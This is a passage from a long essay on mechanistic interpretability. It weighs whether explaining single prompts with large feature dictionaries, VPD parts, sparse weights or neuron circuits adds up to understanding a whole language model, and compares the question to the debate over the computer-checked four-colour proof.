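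The results are very different in the worst case, where an optimiser chose the strengths of the unneeded parts to make the output as wrong as possible. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 if the predictions are identical.

| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
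| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would diverge by at most about 10.8, assuming divergence is measured in nats. After 320 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform model, although every part that was supposed to matter is still active.

### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because it would rule out good decompositions. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits still add a little noise. If 10,000 inactive circuits each contribute 0.01, half upwards and half downwards, the noise nearly cancels. An optimiser that removes the downward contributions and keeps the upward ones leaves a total of 50, which could swamp the real signal, but it would be odd to say that the network was using all 10,000 circuits.

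They therefore make the optimiser use the same mask for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it can't exploit the noise on each text separately. The figures in the table include this restriction, with batches of 128 passages. This makes it harder to attribute the collapse at 320 steps to noise, though an optimiser with nearly 39,000 strengths to adjust may still find some to exploit. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible.

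Bushnaq and colleagues' provisional answer is that a decomposition only has to be robust to the combinations of parts that someone would choose in practice. For example, someone might want to remove a model's knowledge of biology by switching off the parts that it needs only for biology. The decomposition is robust enough for this purpose if the model still behaves normally on other subjects, even if some bizarre combination of parts would break it. For adding up explanations, the combinations that matter are the unions of parts that real inputs need, and they suggest that future versions of the optimiser concentrate on roughly those. Until someone does this, the claim that explanations from VPD add up rests on the average case.

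Another concern is that VPD shortens the list of weights that the network uses on an input, whereas researchers want a short description of the computation those weights perform. A short list doesn't guarantee a short description, because a few parts may interact in a complicated way through the network's neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure a proxy and say that the field has no principled way to measure how simple a part's computation is.

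This also limits what the aggregation condition can show. If it holds, the combined parts produce the right outputs on both inputs, but the reader's explanations of the two inputs may still not combine into one. Those explanations describe how the parts interact, and more parts means more interactions. VPD's attribution graphs track how strongly one part influences another on a given input, but nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph. Early tests suggest that the parts interact more simply than they might have, which Bushnaq and colleagues find encouraging but far from conclusive.

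### Connections that hold on every prompt

Anthropic's transcoders offer another route from single inputs to the whole network. In an attribution graph, part of the influence of feature s on a later feature t runs straight through the residual stream. This part equals the activation of s times a number that is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this number a virtual weight:

Vₛₜ = (the sum of what s writes at the layers before t) · (the direction that t reads).

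The virtual weights form a wiring diagram of the features that can be drawn without any prompt. If the diagram were readable, there would be little need to combine explanations of single prompts.

All the features of a transcoder read from and write to the same residual stream, and there are far more features than perpendicular directions. Almost every feature is therefore connected to almost every later one, including features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental connections interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many led to features with no clear relation to games. The 10 million features of their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model form about 50 trillion pairs, which is too many to check one by one.

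In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference, meaning accidental connections between features, a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to reasoning about the whole model. They add that avoiding it was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. On a single prompt, only the active features matter, so accidental connections to inactive ones drop out. Anthropic's focus on single prompts is therefore partly a way to avoid a problem with global explanations, and doesn't show that people only need explanations of single prompts.

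One remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together. In the simplest version, one averages the direct influence of s on t over many tokens, counting only the tokens where t is active. This is much like averaging the attribution graphs of all those tokens, so it adds up explanations of single inputs quite literally. The version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer gives more weight to tokens where t is strongly active:

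weighted connection = Vₛₜ × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where a is a feature's activation and E is the average over tokens. Suppose feature X has a virtual weight of 2 to the game feature but is never active at the same time, while feature Y has a weight of 0.3 and an average strength of 8 when the game feature fires. The raw weights put X first. The weighted connections are 0 for X and 2.4 for Y.

The game feature's connections made much more sense after this correction, but the correction has three drawbacks. Some connections with tiny virtual weights become very strong, so it does more than filter out interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the result also depends on the dataset that supplies the averages, so it no longer describes the weights alone. The correction also hides inhibition, because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and their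 weighted connection is zero. This would happen with the features for known names that switch off "can't answer" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a global account of when the model declines to answer would have to include them.

The averages also leave out everything that travels through attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later filled part of this gap for single prompts by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they showed that the model attends to "Sally" partly because it is searching for the name of an aunt or uncle. But their method replaces the transcoders with SAEs, which loses the linear connections through the MLPs, and they warn that the resulting influences may be highly specific to the prompt. Their graphs therefore explain more about each prompt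 but may be harder to combine across prompts.

### Why it worked for addition

Ameisen and colleagues got a readable global picture for one task, adding two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could run all of them and plot which problems activate each feature. They kept only the features active on at least ten problems, which left 2,931 in the 18-layer model, about 0.03% of the dictionary. Most of the connections among these features made sense.

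Some features detect one of the two numbers, for example one that ends in 6. Others act like entries in a table of sums, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". These feed into features for the result, such as "the sum ends in 5". The feature for saying a number that ends in 5 gets input from the entries for 6 + 9, 7 + 8, and so on. Other features estimate roughly how large the sum is, and the network combines this estimate with the last digit to give the answer.

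An attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows only one entry of an addition table, 6 + 9. The global weights show the whole table, so here the explanation of one input was an instance of a general rule. Experiments on that prompt mostly supported the explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

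They can also explain why the model needs the table. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly and fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two problems have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems contain the same four numbers. If the first two totals are high enough for the feature to fire, at least one of the other two must be as well. The feature would then also fire on a sum of 4 or 6, so it can't mean "the sum is 5". The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and this argument covers every problem without running any of them.

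For most tasks, nobody can list every possible input, such as every prompt a model might refuse. Ameisen and colleagues still report some success with refusals, since the global inputs to Haiku's "harmful requests" features include features for specific kinds of harm. In general, though, they found global connections rather difficult to understand.

### Larger dictionaries can make explanations harder to merge

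To combine the explanations of two prompts, a researcher has to recognise when the same thing happens in both. Feature splitting makes this harder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that each "say during" feature was active on only some of them. The features became less general as the transcoder grew. Two graphs could therefore describe the same mechanism without sharing any feature for it.

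A larger dictionary can reduce the overlap between explanations of different prompts, even while each explanation becomes more accurate. The argument that dictionary size is harmless because a reader sees only the active features may therefore hold for someone studying one prompt, but it is weaker for someone trying to learn about the model from many. VPD's parts should have less of this problem, since the number in use doesn't grow with the number available, but nobody has yet shown this on a model the size of Haiku.

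Grouping the features can help. If a clustering method like the one in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) put all the "say during" features in one group, two graphs could at least share that group. But Ameisen and colleagues group features by what matters on a given prompt. Their group of "Digital" features for the acronym prompt, for example, would make little sense in a prompt about electronics.

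*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a model's weights, without prompts or a dictionary, to chart how its attention heads and neurons can pass information to each other. Because there is no dictionary to train, there is no reconstruction error. But the map shows every channel that the weights permit, whereas an attribution graph shows the channels that one prompt uses, so real text may never use some of the connections on the map. The paper describes the two as complementary, since transcoder features can be added to the map in the same way as heads and neurons.

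## Whether a capable network can be described with few parts overall

The argument for large dictionaries is that a capable network knows many unrelated facts. A good language model can list the boroughs of London, for example, and nobody could derive that list from the other things it knows. An explanation that covers the model's behaviour on every input has to contain that list and every other unrelated fact the model can produce, so it can't be shorter than those facts.

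Rare concepts greatly increase the total number of features but hardly lengthen the explanation of a single token. Suppose the r-th most common concept occurs on 1/(2r) of all tokens, so the most common occurs on half and the second on a quarter. The average L0 is then 7.2 for a million concepts and 9.0 for 34 million. The 33 million rarest concepts therefore add fewer than two active features per token. But those are a fifth of the features active on an average token, so an explanation that left them out would have gaps on most tokens. Real frequencies surely differ from this rule, but any long tail has a similar effect.

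### What the large dictionaries missed

In 2024, two companies trained very large sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out how many features the dictionary needs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features |
| --- | --- | --- |
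| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

All three dictionaries had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Making the dictionary 32 times larger produced only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the features counted as dead may have been too rare to fire in the test sample of 10 million tokens.

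Templeton and colleagues also looked for features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it occurred in the data. Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The dictionary may still have been too short, or Sonnet may not have a separate direction for each borough. It might represent some boroughs as combinations of more general features and store the facts about them in the connections between features. A longer dictionary would then only add names for these combinations, and the full explanation would still be long because it would have to include the connections.

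*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the largest dictionary's 34 million features were about 2,800 times the number of dimensions in Sonnet's activations. The estimate assumes that Sonnet was as wide as GPT-3, since Anthropic hasn't published its size. The post also cites theory and experiments suggesting that the number of things a network can learn grows with the square of its width. The square of 12,000 is 144 million, so 34 million features may not be excessive. However, the rule only describes how fast the number grows, so it doesn't determine how many features Sonnet has.

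Replacing a layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE reduced performance to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The SAE looked much better by an older measure, recovering 98.2% of the performance lost when the layer's activations are deleted altogether. Even a poor SAE scores well on this measure, because deleting the activations does so much damage.

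Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed longer dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features. This is what one would expect if the dictionary has to grow with the model's knowledge. They also fitted a formula for the error with n features in the dictionary and k active per token:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

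The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on n at all. Putting numbers into the formula gives the share of the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained:

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

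The last two rows extrapolate far beyond anything OpenAI trained. Still, if the formula is roughly right, most of the error at 16 million features would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that sparse features can't capture.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split this leftover error in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear part shrank as the dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same at a fixed L0. They then trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable features, so this part probably contains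 fewer undiscovered concepts. It still harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The persistent error is weak evidence for a long tail of missing features, because part of it seems to come from a limit of the method. Larger dictionaries pick up some missing concepts, but a dictionary could have a feature for every fact and still fail to reproduce the network.

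### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can try to train a simpler network instead of explaining an ordinary one with a huge dictionary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with nearly all of the models' weights set to zero.

After each step, the training procedure kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share it kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The procedure also let only a quarter of the activations at each point be non-zero. With so few non-zero weights, each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

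To see whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. In a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections.

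The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and uses two brackets when the average is high. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the task was not designed to find this failure.

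Neither circuit explains the whole network. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each.

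*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain weights one at a time, without starting from a task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. It adds that a large fraction of all the weights therefore have explanations, but this counts the zeros, which need none. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9% of the weights count as explained before any non-zero weight is interpreted, so the fraction of non-zero weights explained is more informative. Even if that fraction reached 100%, a model with 10 million non-zero weights would have 10 million explanations.

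Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same capability. This is partly because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

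With the number of non-zero weights fixed, wider models were both more capable and easier to interpret, partly because a wider network offers more places to put each weight. Specifying the position of each non-zero weight takes about log₂ N bits, where N is the total number of weights, so each one takes more bits in a wider network, just as naming an active feature does in a longer dictionary. Some neurons in these models still have several meanings, and Gao and colleagues say that eliminating such neurons may take widths in the millions, like those of SAEs. A network with few connections could then have as many units as the dictionaries it was supposed to replace.

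They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training maps at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's "quotation type" signal and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. So far, these are two examples in a four-layer model.

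### Sparse attention in an existing model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a trained model and remove only the links between tokens. Normally, an attention head gives every earlier token at least a little weight. They add an on-off gate to each link, which is open with probability

σ(q · k),

where q and k are the vectors that the head already uses to match the two tokens, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Further training then minimises the expected number of open links while holding the model's loss below a chosen limit.

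GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. In a text of 64 tokens, this leaves each GPT-2 head with fewer than ten links on average. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. OLMo also kept most of its performance on benchmarks. Even small differences in loss can represent a lot of training. In Goodfire's small model, a gap of about 0.01 corresponded to 18% of the model's training.

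The circuits for single tasks also shrank. Draye and colleagues needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. In GPT-2, they needed 9 heads instead of 61 for the task of copying a letter from a repeated sequence.

Sparsity helps with the part of attribution graphs that was hardest to explain. When GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is", more than forty heads carry the influence of the "large" features to the answer in the ordinary model, but only five do in the sparse model. A researcher can check why each of those five attends to the tokens it does.

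However, the number of features stays the same. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders of equal size on both versions of GPT-2, with 32 times as many features per layer as the activations have dimensions, or about 295,000 features in total. The weights and MLPs also remain dense.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Changing the network or training a dictionary may also be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small circuits among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test is subject-verb agreement, such as whether "The parents" should continue with "are" or "is". They score each neuron by how much its activation changes when "parents" becomes "parent", multiplied by how strongly that activation affects the choice of verb. Then they keep the highest-scoring neurons, freeze the others at their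 average activations, and measure how much of the preference for the right verb remains.

About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it, roughly as few as with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output after the network had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

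Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total. This is far fewer than the millions of features in the largest dictionaries, and using the network's own neurons introduces no reconstruction error. But the list of neurons is shorter partly because each neuron tends to respond to a wider range of inputs than a feature does. Templeton and colleagues found randomly chosen SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet considerably more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons.

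The figure of 200 also applies only to explaining why the model prefers "are" to "is", not why it expects a verb at all. Arora and colleagues needed far more connections than neurons, about 100,000 to recover just over 80% of the preference. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method found 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these by hand and sorted those into six groups.

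### What each result makes small

| Approach | Model | What is few | What remains large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training with sparse weights | Small models of Python code | Non-zero weights, and connections per task | The number of neurons, and the computing cost |
| Sparse attention | GPT-2 and OLMo-7B | Links between tokens on each input, and heads and connections per task | Weights, MLP neurons and transcoder features |
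| Neuron circuits | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons per task | The neurons' meanings, and the connections between them |

None of the three shows a capable model with few features in total. The weight-sparse models come closest to being sparse as a whole, but they are far from capable. The other two use fairly capable models but mainly reduce the number of parts that matter for one input or one task. A small number per task does not limit the total, since a million tasks could each use a different 200 features.

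VPD, which splits weights into parts, gives a better idea of the total, because the number of parts it used barely depended on how many were available. It found about 10,000 parts in a model with 67 million parameters, or one for every 6,700. At the same rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would have about a million parts. Nobody has tested whether the rate holds in larger models, and it could fall if they reuse their parts more.

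### A few mechanisms and many facts

The argument from rare facts shows that a complete explanation has to be long, but not that the network needs many mechanisms. A model could answer every question about state capitals with one procedure that looks up a city's state and then that state's capital in a long table. Someone who understood the procedure and knew what kind of facts the table contained would understand how the model answers all of these questions, even if they hadn't learned the capitals.

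Llama 3.1 8B shows signs of this division. Arora and colleagues tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions like the one asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Changing the neuron's activation made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. That neuron works across many states, while others in the Dallas circuit are specific to Texas.

Alongside their sparse weights, OpenAI's weight-sparse models have a separate table that adjusts the prediction of the next token based only on the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, and none of them has to be zero. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to memorise which tokens tend to follow which. The table adds millions of parts to a global count, but one sentence is enough to explain what it does.

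Facts and procedures are harder to separate in an ordinary network, where they may share the same weights and neurons. They can also affect each other. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognising a name switches off the "can't answer" features. Procedures may also have a long tail. A model that can write legal contracts, debug old Fortran and scan Latin verse may have learned thousands of specialised methods with little in common. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

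Researchers could test this by combining the circuits for more and more tasks and counting the distinct parts. A short account of the mechanisms would be possible if most new tasks reused parts already found and the new parts mostly stored facts, but not if each new kind of task kept adding procedures. The figures for weight-sparse models and neuron circuits are averages per task, so they don't settle this.

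## Whether an explanation that nobody can survey whole gives understanding

Suppose engineers had a correctly labeled dictionary of 30 million features for a capable model, and a program that could produce a short, correct explanation of the model's behavior on any prompt within seconds. A researcher using these tools would only ever read a small fraction of the dictionary. She would understand the model on some philosophical accounts of understanding, but on others she would only have access to many facts about it.

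### Working through the whole model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Given an input and the model's parameters, the person should be able to work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. This standard is attractive because it covers rules that haven't come up yet. Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone born on 29 February. Someone who has read the whole model knows this, but someone who has read correct explanations of a thousand random decisions has about an even chance of never having seen the rule.

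People can disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but Lipton points out that human capacities are so limited that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. A person who did one multiplication every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 64 years to run a single token through Goodfire's small 67-million-parameter model. By this standard no language model is interpretable, and neither are decision trees that are deep enough or linear models with enough variables. Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than either.

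He also notes that a decision tree can be much larger than the path one case takes through it, and suggests that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. He doesn't choose between them. Two later surveys lean towards total size. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) observes that a person couldn't work out the decision in her head if the model had a very large number of simple rules, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) requires that she can reason about the model as a whole. Capping the depth of a decision tree, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), limits both the model's size and the computation per prediction, because a shallow tree is also small.

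Doctors can understand the human body, and lawyers the tax code, though neither subject meets this standard. Lipton notes that humans have none of the kinds of transparency he describes. Someone can also meet the standard without understanding much. A person could work through every multiplication in a tiny network and get the right output without knowing why the procedure gives it.

### Getting a lot out of a little

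Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic for an exam. If he had forgotten one line in the middle, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. A logician remembers how the proof is structured, knows the rules of the system and can fill in the rest. Wilkenfeld thinks that understanding is being in the logician's position, and that one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter representation.

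Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher had a similar idea earlier. They held that science gives understanding by unifying, which for Kitcher means deriving many conclusions from few patterns of argument. Newton's laws are the usual example, since the same few equations describe both a falling apple and the orbit of the moon.

A list of millions of local explanations does badly on either account. A researcher who knows how the model closed one bracket and why it refused one request has learned two facts from two explanations, and a longer list would still give only one fact per explanation. Wilkenfeld says that someone doesn't understand much if they only know which button to push to launch a program that makes predictions, or only know whom to ask. The same is true of someone who can only run the program with the 30 million labels.

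He is more generous to scientists who need computers. He thinks an astronomer whose computer has frozen still understands supernovae if she knows roughly what the calculation would give, could run it properly and remembers earlier results. The researcher with the dictionary might be in the same position if she could say, before looking anything up, roughly which features would be active and what they would do.

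Defenders of large dictionaries might reply that the network is complicated. But Wilkenfeld argues that any state of mind that counts as understanding has to fit into a mind, so it must be simpler than a complicated thing it is about. Heat comes from the motion of far more molecules than any network has weights, and physicists understand it through a few general principles and ways of recovering the details when they need them. This is a good reply, but it works for gases because one molecule is much like another. The boroughs of London differ from one another, and the procedures for scanning Latin verse and debugging Fortran may too.

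But short descriptions aren't enough for understanding. Logicians can write all of propositional logic with a single connective that means "not both". This system is more unified than the usual one with "and", "or" and "not", but hardly anyone can think in it. Wilkenfeld takes this objection to unificationism from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. It also applies to the bit counts for dictionaries, which measure what a computer has to store rather than what a person can use.

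Suppose 22 data points follow a simple curve with some noise. A complicated curve that follows the noise describes them more briefly than the simple curve plus 22 corrections. Wilkenfeld also accepts the awkward consequence that someone who wants to understand only these points understands them better through the complicated curve. By the same reasoning, a researcher who cares about only one prompt may be best off with an explanation that fits only that prompt.

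### Answering any question on demand

Other philosophers tie understanding to what a person can do. According to Wilkenfeld, Alison Hills holds that understanding involves being able to follow, construct and modify explanations. Henk de Regt holds that it involves being able to recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory.

On these accounts, a person can understand something without holding all of it in her head. A tax lawyer who hasn't memorised the tax code can still handle a strange case by finding the relevant provisions and working out how they apply. The length of the code doesn't stop her as long as each case involves only a few provisions. Similarly, nobody holds a whole operating system in mind, but a programmer can repair one function because she can read it without reading the others. Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic argue that people can likewise understand a neural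 network too large to hold in mind if they can understand each of its parts independently.

This is the best case for judging explanations only by their length on each input, but it assumes that the parts behave the same way wherever they appear. The lawyer also has to know where the definitions are and that a specific rule usually overrides a general one, or she would misread the provisions she found. *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) counts only manipulations that a person can carry out mentally, so it would give her credit for knowing how the code works but not for the lookup.

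### Whether the parts can be read separately

The programmer relies on the condition that Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity. In symbols, if z is the list of feature activations on a token, and z₁, z₂ and so on each contain just one of the active features, an explanation e meets the condition if

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

If it fails, the reader has more to consider than the 312 million pairs of features in Bloom's dictionary, because there are about 10¹⁹⁵ ways to choose 65 active features from its 25,000.

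Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that any SAE with an ordinary decoder satisfies the condition, because its reconstruction is a sum of directions. But meanings don't always add up as vectors do, since a fake gun, for example, isn't a gun. Olah's related idea, "composition as addition", concerns the concepts behind the data, and an SAE's directions would add up even if those concepts didn't.

The effects of features may not add up either. Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise, and features A and B each contribute 1 to that input. Either feature alone has no effect on the output, but together they produce an output of 1. A reader with a correct note on each feature ("no effect on this neuron") would wrongly predict an output of 0 when both are active. Networks contain many such thresholds. The inputs to a feature in an attribution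 graph do add up, but only with the attention patterns frozen for that one prompt.

Independent additivity can also fail if a part's meaning changes from one input to another. The "starts with S" feature that stays off for the word "short" is an example, and so are the parts of Goodfire's model that have two unrelated jobs. Nobody can see this from a single explanation, because the evidence is in how the part behaves on other inputs. Even someone who reads only one explanation therefore relies on claims about the rest of the data.

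The approach could still work if the features interact only within small groups. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest trees of features, which would allow this because a reader could learn each tree as a unit. If Bloom's 25,000 features formed groups of five that interacted only internally, there would be 50,000 pairs to check instead of 312 million. Researchers would have to test whether real features fall into groups like these, and they can't do that by explaining one prompt at a time.

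### A proof that nobody can check by hand

Mathematicians had a similar debate in the 1970s about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The strategy for proving it goes back to Alfred Kempe in 1879 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). If some maps need five colours, there must be a smallest such map. The first step is to show that this map contains at least one configuration from a certain list, which Kempe called an unavoidable set. The second is to show that each configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that you can take it out, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the missing piece back without needing a fifth. The smallest map that needs five colours would then need only four, which is a contradiction.

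Kempe's list had only a handful of configurations, and 11 years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in his proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a correct proof in 1977, but their list had more than a thousand cases, which they needed a computer to check. Appel recalled that in one early audience, people over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

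Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof meant changing the concept of proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Proofs convince people, mathematicians can survey them, and logicians can write them out formally.
2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
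3. Trust in the computer rests on empirical facts about hardware and software, so using it brings an experiment into mathematics.
4. The four-colour theorem is therefore the first that mathematicians know a posteriori, meaning from experience, and experimental kinds of error can affect it.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A proof doesn't become a different kind of thing because a student can't follow it, or because only a computer can. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but saw nothing new in it, since people who calculate by hand also rely on experience. Swart (1980) thought it reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko about how people know the theorem, but added that a computer's report of a proof can be more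 trustworthy than a person's.

Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking every step. *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (Bassler, 2006) distinguishes local from global surveyability. As Secco and Pereira explain it, a proof is locally surveyable if people can check its steps, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) adds a middle level, at which a reader grasps steps in groups. Researchers do something similar when they merge the nodes of an attribution graph.

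### Where the comparison breaks down

As with the four-colour proof, a person can examine any one part of a dictionary of features but not the whole. Engineers can also have a machine do the checking, as Appel and Haken did, and already use language models to label and score features.

The four-colour proof has a short argument that ties its cases together. If the list is unavoidable and every configuration on it is reducible, the theorem holds for every map. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* describes a version in which a proof-checking program verifies the argument, so the way the steps combine has been checked too. In Bassler's terms, the proof is globally surveyable, although nobody can survey it locally by hand. The dictionary is closer to the reverse, because even if every label is right, we can't infer the model's next answer from the labels. The features may interact, and the reconstruction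 error may matter. The aggregation condition of Bushnaq and colleagues would supply part of the missing guarantee, but the evidence so far supports the condition only on average.

A small share of wrong labels can also affect many explanations. If 1% of the labels in Bloom's dictionary were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, about 48% of tokens would have at least one wrong label among their 65.

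Even a guarantee doesn't settle whether anyone understands the result, since Tymoczko and his critics were arguing about how people know that the theorem is true. Robin Thomas, who helped to produce a simpler version of the proof in the 1990s, wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem "is not yet fully understood". A more extreme case is a 2016 proof by Marijn Heule and collaborators, which takes up 200 terabytes according to Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*. The proof shows that the whole numbers up to 7,825 can't be split into two groups without one group containing a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, but it gives a reader hardly any idea why the limit is 7,825.

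### Understanding one run and understanding the system

Part of the disagreement arises because people use one word for different achievements. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three ways a computer system can be transparent. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. Creel recommends aiming for whichever is most useful for the task.

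A million attribution graphs and a good general account of a model explain different things. Each graph gives something like run transparency, because it shows which features contributed to an output such as "Austin" on one prompt. A reader can have this with very little functional transparency. Someone who had seen only the graph for 36 + 59, for instance, wouldn't know about the rest of the model's addition table. Conversely, someone who knows exactly how long division works can't tell from that why a calculator gave a particular wrong answer.

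Neural networks fit this scheme a little awkwardly. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and engineers wrote it, so the model's literal structure is known. But what the model has learned is in its weights, which nobody wrote. The closest equivalent to structural transparency is therefore knowing what each part of the weights does on any input.

### How two researchers weigh simplicity and unification

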